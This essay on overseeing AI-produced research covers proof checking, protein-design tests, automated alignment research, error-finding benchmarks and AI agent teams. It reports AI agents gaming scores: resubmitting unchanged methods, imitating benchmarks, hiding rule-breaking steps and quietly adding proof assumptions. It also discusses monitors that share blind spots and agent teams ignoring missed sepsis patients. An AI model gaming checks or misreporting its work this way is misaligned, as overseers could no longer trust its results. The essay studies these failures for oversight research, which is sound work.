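Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for exposition, refereeing and other work that helps people digest results. He also suggests that authors should publish a result only if they can give a clear, correct, expert-level talk on it that credits others properly. On his view, a proof that nobody can explain is incomplete even if a proof assistant has verified it. If journals applied this rule to the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge would have to learn more of the theory before he could publish a paper. Other mathematicians would lose little, because they could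 still download the code and rely on the theorem.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted a similar rule for 2027. Its program committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but each can submit at most five papers, and every paper needs a video in which one of its authors explains the work. The conference also lists submissions publicly under their authors' names. Even with these limits, the list had 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as each of the previous two conferences received.

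The video at least requires one author to prepare an explanation, and other researchers can learn from it. It is a fairly weak test of understanding, because an author can rehearse a script, possibly one that AI wrote. Reviewers would learn more by asking the author what happens to the proof if one of its assumptions changes.

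## Does overseeing AI-produced science require understanding it?

A reviewer who asks what happens when an assumption changes is testing whether the author understands the paper. It is less clear how much reviewers, and others who must decide what to do with AI-produced research, need to understand it themselves. An editor decides whether to publish a result, an engineer decides whether to use it, and an AI company decides whether a safety method is good enough to use in training a model. None of them has time to study hundreds of results closely.

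How much overseers of AI-produced science need to understand depends on what they are deciding and on whether anyone can test the result without following the reasoning behind it. A good test can replace most of the understanding when they only have to decide whether to accept a result, but it helps much less when they have to extend the result or notice that something has gone wrong.

### What an overseer has to decide

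The table shows what an overseer needs to understand when a sound test exists, such as a proof checker or a good experiment.

| Decision | Claim and assumptions | Interfaces between parts | Overview | Details |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept the result | Yes | No | No | No |
| Rely on it in use | Yes, and whether the assumptions hold in this use | Only where her own work connects to it | No | No |
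| Extend it | Yes | Yes | Yes | For the parts she changes |
| Notice that something is wrong | Yes | Yes | Yes | For the parts she suspects |

The volunteers who checked the Riemann proof accepted it this way, without needing to know what a theta lift is. But they did have to look at the statement and the assumptions, because Lean also accepts correct proofs of weaker statements, as it did when Axiom's agents quietly added assumptions.

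Someone who relies on a result also has to know whether its assumptions hold where she uses it. For example, the proof that the fast 1976 test for primes is correct assumes the generalized Riemann hypothesis. A proof of only the ordinary Riemann hypothesis would not guarantee the test's answers for a programmer who uses it. She could learn this from the theorem's statement without reading its proof.

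To extend a result, a person usually needs to know why it holds. Viazovska and her colleagues could extend her sphere-packing proof from eight dimensions to 24 because they knew what a magic function had to do. An overseer can sometimes leave the extension to AI and only decide whether to accept the new result. But if she doesn't understand why the original result holds, she will have little basis for judging which extensions are worth trying.

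People need some expectation of what should have happened to notice a mistake. The OPERA physicists kept looking for a fault because their measurement of faster-than-light neutrinos contradicted well-tested physics. Somebody had to be able to examine the timing system, though not all of them needed to know every detail of the experiment.

Without a checker or an experiment, people have to go through the details of a result before anyone can accept it. The referees of the Kepler conjecture proof tried to do this for years.

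### Proteins that nobody has to understand

Protein design is a good example of research that people can oversee with little understanding. Many medicines work by binding, or attaching, to a particular protein in the body. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described an attempt to design small proteins that bind to five such targets. GPT-6.2 proposed three-dimensional shapes, and specialized models then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. The protein company Onava made 322 of these candidates and found that 35, or about 11 percent, bound to their targets.

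Almost nine out of ten designs failed, but this does little harm because the experiment shows which ones. A biologist can use the 35 that worked without knowing why the model produced those shapes, just as she could if they came from a person or a random number generator.

The success rate gives some indication of how efficient this approach is. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), compares it with the 19 percent in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design program. Vonk (2026), in *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab*, reports a higher rate from an earlier Anthropic project, in which Claude chose and ran existing design programs itself and 354 of its 1,320 designs bound, or about 27 percent. The targets were different, so these rates don't rank the methods. Vonk is more impressed that two outside laboratories made the measurements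 than by the percentage, and for oversight he is right, because the evidence that a design works is equally good whichever method produced it.

However, the overseer does have to understand the test. Suppose a test detects every design that binds, but also gives a positive result for 1 percent of those that don't. If 100 out of 1,000 designs bind, about 109 will test positive, and 9 of those results will be false. If only 10 bind, about 20 will test positive, and half of those results will be false. So the fewer designs that bind, the more accurate the test has to be, or the more it helps to repeat it on the designs that tested positive.

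She also has to know what the test doesn't measure. A Japanese news report, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), notes that binding is only one step, and that tests of specificity, stability, biological activity and safety come later. A protein that binds to its target and a dozen other proteins could make a bad drug. Onava's measurements are a good reason to accept that 35 designs bind, but they don't justify giving any of them to a patient.

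The measurements don't explain the pattern of successes either. Eighteen of the 35 bound to one target, IL-17A, while only one bound to TrkA. Someone who wants a protein for a sixth target can't tell from these numbers whether that target will be easy or hard to bind. She can ask the model for designs and test those too, which may be quicker than finding out why TrkA is difficult, as long as tests are cheap.

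### Safety research with a score

Researchers can also test some work on AI safety. Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, and many of the ways current systems fail to do so can be measured. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten such failures, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying harmful instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five AI agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed ways to train a small model, tried each method for about 30 minutes and received a score.

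The score combined results from three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test cases. For each benchmark, the researchers measured the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one, then calculated the fraction of that gap a method closed. The score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that closed 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero. This prevented an agent from succeeding by fixing only one form of the problem. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general tasks.

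For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents never saw. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 people with experience in safety research each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. According to Anthropic, the AI method closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, while the human idea closed 20 percent.

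The comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people could not test and revise their ideas. Each AI score is also the best of about 150, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. If 150 equally good methods had random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top score would be about 5 points too high on average. The unseen benchmark is more reliable because the agents couldn't optimize for it.

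An overseer could accept many of these methods without knowing why they work, but people had already put much of their own understanding into the benchmarks. They had to know that a harmful request can come as a role-play, a rewording or a string of odd characters before they could test whether a model resists all three. When the agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, let the agents search for promising methods, and then refine what the agents find.

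Scores alone also wouldn't have shown how the agents got them. The researchers monitored 1,601 runs and excluded the 2.4 percent in which they detected cheating. In some of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, it built training data to imitate the benchmark, or hid a step that broke the rules. A monitor had to read each method's code and approve the method, but the monitor and the agents were both Claude Opus 4.8, so they might overlook the same things.

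Before each training run, the agent had to write a short paper describing its method's motivation, data and training objective. It could not change the paper after seeing the result, and another monitor rejected any method whose code did something materially different from what the paper described. A person who reads such a paper can ask whether the motivation makes sense and what would happen with different data, which she could not do if she saw only a score of 85 percent.

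### Research without an answer key

Chen and colleagues chose failures that people already knew how to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) is about the remaining tasks, which it calls fuzzy and hard to supervise. It considers a plan in which AI agents help people align the next generation of agents, which then help with the generation after that. The plan could fail because the agents sabotage it or because nobody finds a solution, though in the second case people would at least know they had failed. The paper's greater concern is that the research could look convincing but contain a critical error that neither people nor agents notice. This could happen even if every agent were honest, and people would then be confident that the next generation was safe when it wasn't.

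Onava could make 322 proteins and discard the 287 that failed. Developers can't use the same trial and error to find ways of controlling a very capable AI system if a single failure might be impossible to undo. They can test a method on weaker systems first, but they need a reason to think it will still work on a stronger one. If that reason is wrong, they won't find out from the tests they have already run. People therefore have to understand why the method works and when it would fail.

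There is some evidence that results carry over. Chen and colleagues also had agents train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and it came close to the released model's scores on the ten failures after about 2,400 training examples. They caution that this doesn't apply to alignment in general. A model can improve on all ten known failures while getting worse in a way nobody has thought to measure.

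Without a test, people have to rely on judgment, and AI may not be much help with it yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals for safety research, each labeled with the one experienced researchers preferred. The researchers discussed their disagreements before giving final scores, and the benchmark includes only pairs on which they felt strongly. Even so, Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the label only 77 percent of the time. The AI model Fable 5 agreed 60 percent of the time, which is barely distinguishable from the 50 percent expected from guessing, because the margin of error with 92 pairs is about ten points either way.

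It is hard to say how much this matters. One commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that Fable 5 had used few tokens and couldn't search the web. More fundamentally, the benchmark measures agreement with researchers, not whether the research turned out well. A model would lose points for disagreeing with the researchers even if its answer reflected something they had missed. Other fields have a similar problem. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) judges answers about 1,099 machine-learning proposals against the scores that reviewers gave to the papers the proposals came from.

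*Can we safely automate alignment research* distinguishes between evaluating research by its output and evaluating the process that produced it. An overseer who can't judge the output can still read the agents' code, check whether they planned their analysis in advance, and look for signs of cheating. These checks give her good reasons to trust careful work, much as physicists trust an analysis that their colleagues have reviewed. But they are less useful for catching an honest mistake that everyone involved would make.

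### Judging one alleged error at a time

People can sometimes oversee work that they couldn't evaluate as a whole. For example, someone might claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. This is true for every n from 0 to 39, so a reader who tries a few examples may well believe it. But if a critic suggests n = 40, the reader can calculate that the result is 1,681, or 41², and see that the claim is false without knowing anything else about primes.

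*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to test AI models. One model writes a mathematical question and an answer, and other models look for errors in both. If no error is confirmed, the other models try to answer the question, and the model that wrote it looks for errors in their answers. A model that alleges an error has to point to something specific, such as a counterexample or a faulty step. Other models then judge the allegation, and if they don't all agree, a person decides whether that error is real, without judging the whole answer.

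The researchers tested this on eight models, which wrote 352 questions and gave 2,464 answers to each other's questions. Judging took people with graduate degrees in mathematics or computer science about 90 hours, roughly two minutes per answer. The resulting ranking was close to the models' ranking on three mathematics competitions, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.85. It barely changed when GPT-3.5, a much weaker model, replaced the people as the final judge. This suggests that judges can be much less capable than the models they judge, as long as they only have to rule on narrow claims.

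A surviving answer may still be wrong, because the critics may have missed an error. Marro and colleagues looked for pairs of surviving answers to the same question that contradicted each other, since at least one of the two must be wrong. They found contradictions in 160 of 3,779 pairs, or about 4 percent. Between the strongest models, the rate was at most 0.4 percent. They take this as a sign that fewer errors will survive as models improve. They may be right, but two strong models that make the same mistake don't contradict each other, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns about this kind of error.

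The method also needs errors that a critic can point to, so it can't deal with obfuscated arguments, whose flaws nobody can locate. Marro and colleagues say it works best where a wrong answer leaves evidence that someone can check from a short excerpt. Many claims about safety leave no such evidence when they are wrong. If a proposal relies on a model behaving the same way when it believes nobody is watching, a critic can call this doubtful but may have no counterexample.

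Under one of their rules, which would be useful more widely, a critic can also win by showing that an answer omits steps a judge would need to check it or includes a computation too long to check. This gives a model a reason to write answers that people can follow, whereas an AI system that only has to satisfy a proof checker gets no reward for doing so.

### When nobody checks the whole

Overseers also have to watch for problems that don't belong to any single part. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same programming tasks to a single AI agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The goals were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and to keep the average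 cost at or below $1,000 per patient.

Nobody could meet both requirements. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. An average limit of $1,000 per patient allowed treatment for at most 14 of the 100 patients, but 28 had sepsis. The agents therefore had to decide how many missed cases to accept to save money.

Teams caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. The difference was about 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, and about 35 with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. Each programmer worked on one module, and teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data. When they did discover that it was missing patients, they were less likely to try to fix it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a social psychology term for everyone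 in a group leaving a problem to somebody else.

Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. After controlling for whether anyone had tested the program, discovered the harm and tried to fix it, the gap fell to about 4 points, so these behaviors accounted for 84 percent of it. This is a correlation, and something else about the runs could have influenced both the behaviors and the scores. The AI model that labeled the behaviors also had access to each run's final result, though it had to quote evidence from the transcripts. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gaps were 3 to 17 points, and the same behaviors consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

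Most of the obvious remedies did not work reliably. The researchers tried a group chat, several kinds of peer review, review by the manager, and reviewers told to think about the safety of the whole system. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements and made one programmer responsible for the safety of the finished system, with permission to change any file. The document alone did little to make agents test the program, but it seemed to make their decisions more cautious.

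The sepsis teams failed because they made a choice between money and patients that may never have been any agent's decision, not because of a mistake in a module. Philosophers have raised the same concern about judgment calls in large human collaborations. An overseer who checks that every module meets its specification would find nothing wrong, so she also needs to ask who decided how the whole system should behave and whether anyone ran that system.

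### How to divide AI research so that people can oversee it

These findings suggest some practical requirements for dividing research among AI agents, although the evidence for them is uneven.

Each part should make sense to a person who hasn't seen the rest. An overseer can question, test on an example or use elsewhere a claim like "This method reduces deception on four benchmarks without making the model worse at mathematics", but can't do that with "Task 212 of 380 is complete". This advice is supported mainly by the history of mathematics, where people reused lemmas and learned little from long lists of cases. The experiments on how students read proofs were small or discouraging. None of the studies above compared different ways of dividing the same AI research to see which people understood best.

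Interfaces between subtasks should be short but include every assumption. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they treat one another like tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, and have more trouble when they deal with one another as equals with no clear hierarchy. This is evidence that good interfaces help agents get work done, but whether they help people understand the work depends on what the interfaces leave out. A short statement that hides an assumption is worse than a long one that includes it, because everyone who relies on that subtask's result will inherit the mistake. Programs can catch some hidden assumptions, as Lean does when it lists the axioms behind a theorem, but most research has no such program.

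A named person should be answerable for the overview. The best evidence for this comes from the sepsis experiment. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar finding, that a designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved results when agents working for different users shared a budget. The best remedy depended on the setting, however. When agents placed a group food order, blocking the order until they had read their messages rescued more failed orders than running the task again. In both studies the leaders were AI agents, and the researchers measured how well the teams performed, not what anybody understood. For people, the evidence comes from cases such as the classification of the finite simple groups, where repairs were possible because a few experts knew how the parts fit together.

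An AI lead can make sure that somebody runs the complete program. But if people are to decide whether to use it, one of them needs to understand it well enough to say what it trades off and what would change her mind. Making her answerable for the result doesn't by itself give her that understanding. She also needs the authority to stop the work and the time to follow it. The maintainers of the Equational Theories Project found that following the work could be a full-time job with a little over fifty contributors, and an AI fleet may have thousands of agents.

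So somebody should test the overseer's understanding. Her own word isn't enough, because she may misjudge how much she understands, and it is easy to rehearse a summary written by an AI system. But no study described here has tested overseers this way, so we don't know whether doing so would lead to better decisions.

Questions test an overseer's understanding most convincingly when someone can check the answers afterwards. An examiner could remove an assumption, ask the overseer which parts of the argument would fail, and then have the agents rerun the work without it. In safety research, the overseer could predict before an experiment which kinds of deception a method will not affect. These tests take time, so it makes sense to reserve them for results that people will build on or have to trust without a test. There is little point in examining anyone on a lemma that a proof checker has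 accepted and nobody plans to extend.

The protein designs show how such a test could work and how it could mislead. Suppose a biologist had picked 20 of the 322 designs before Onava tested them. Random picks would have included about two that bind, with less than a 2 percent chance of six or more. But she could also have reached six knowing only that IL-17A was an easy target, by picking only designs for it. In a fairer test, she would choose among designs for the same target and explain her choices before they were tested.
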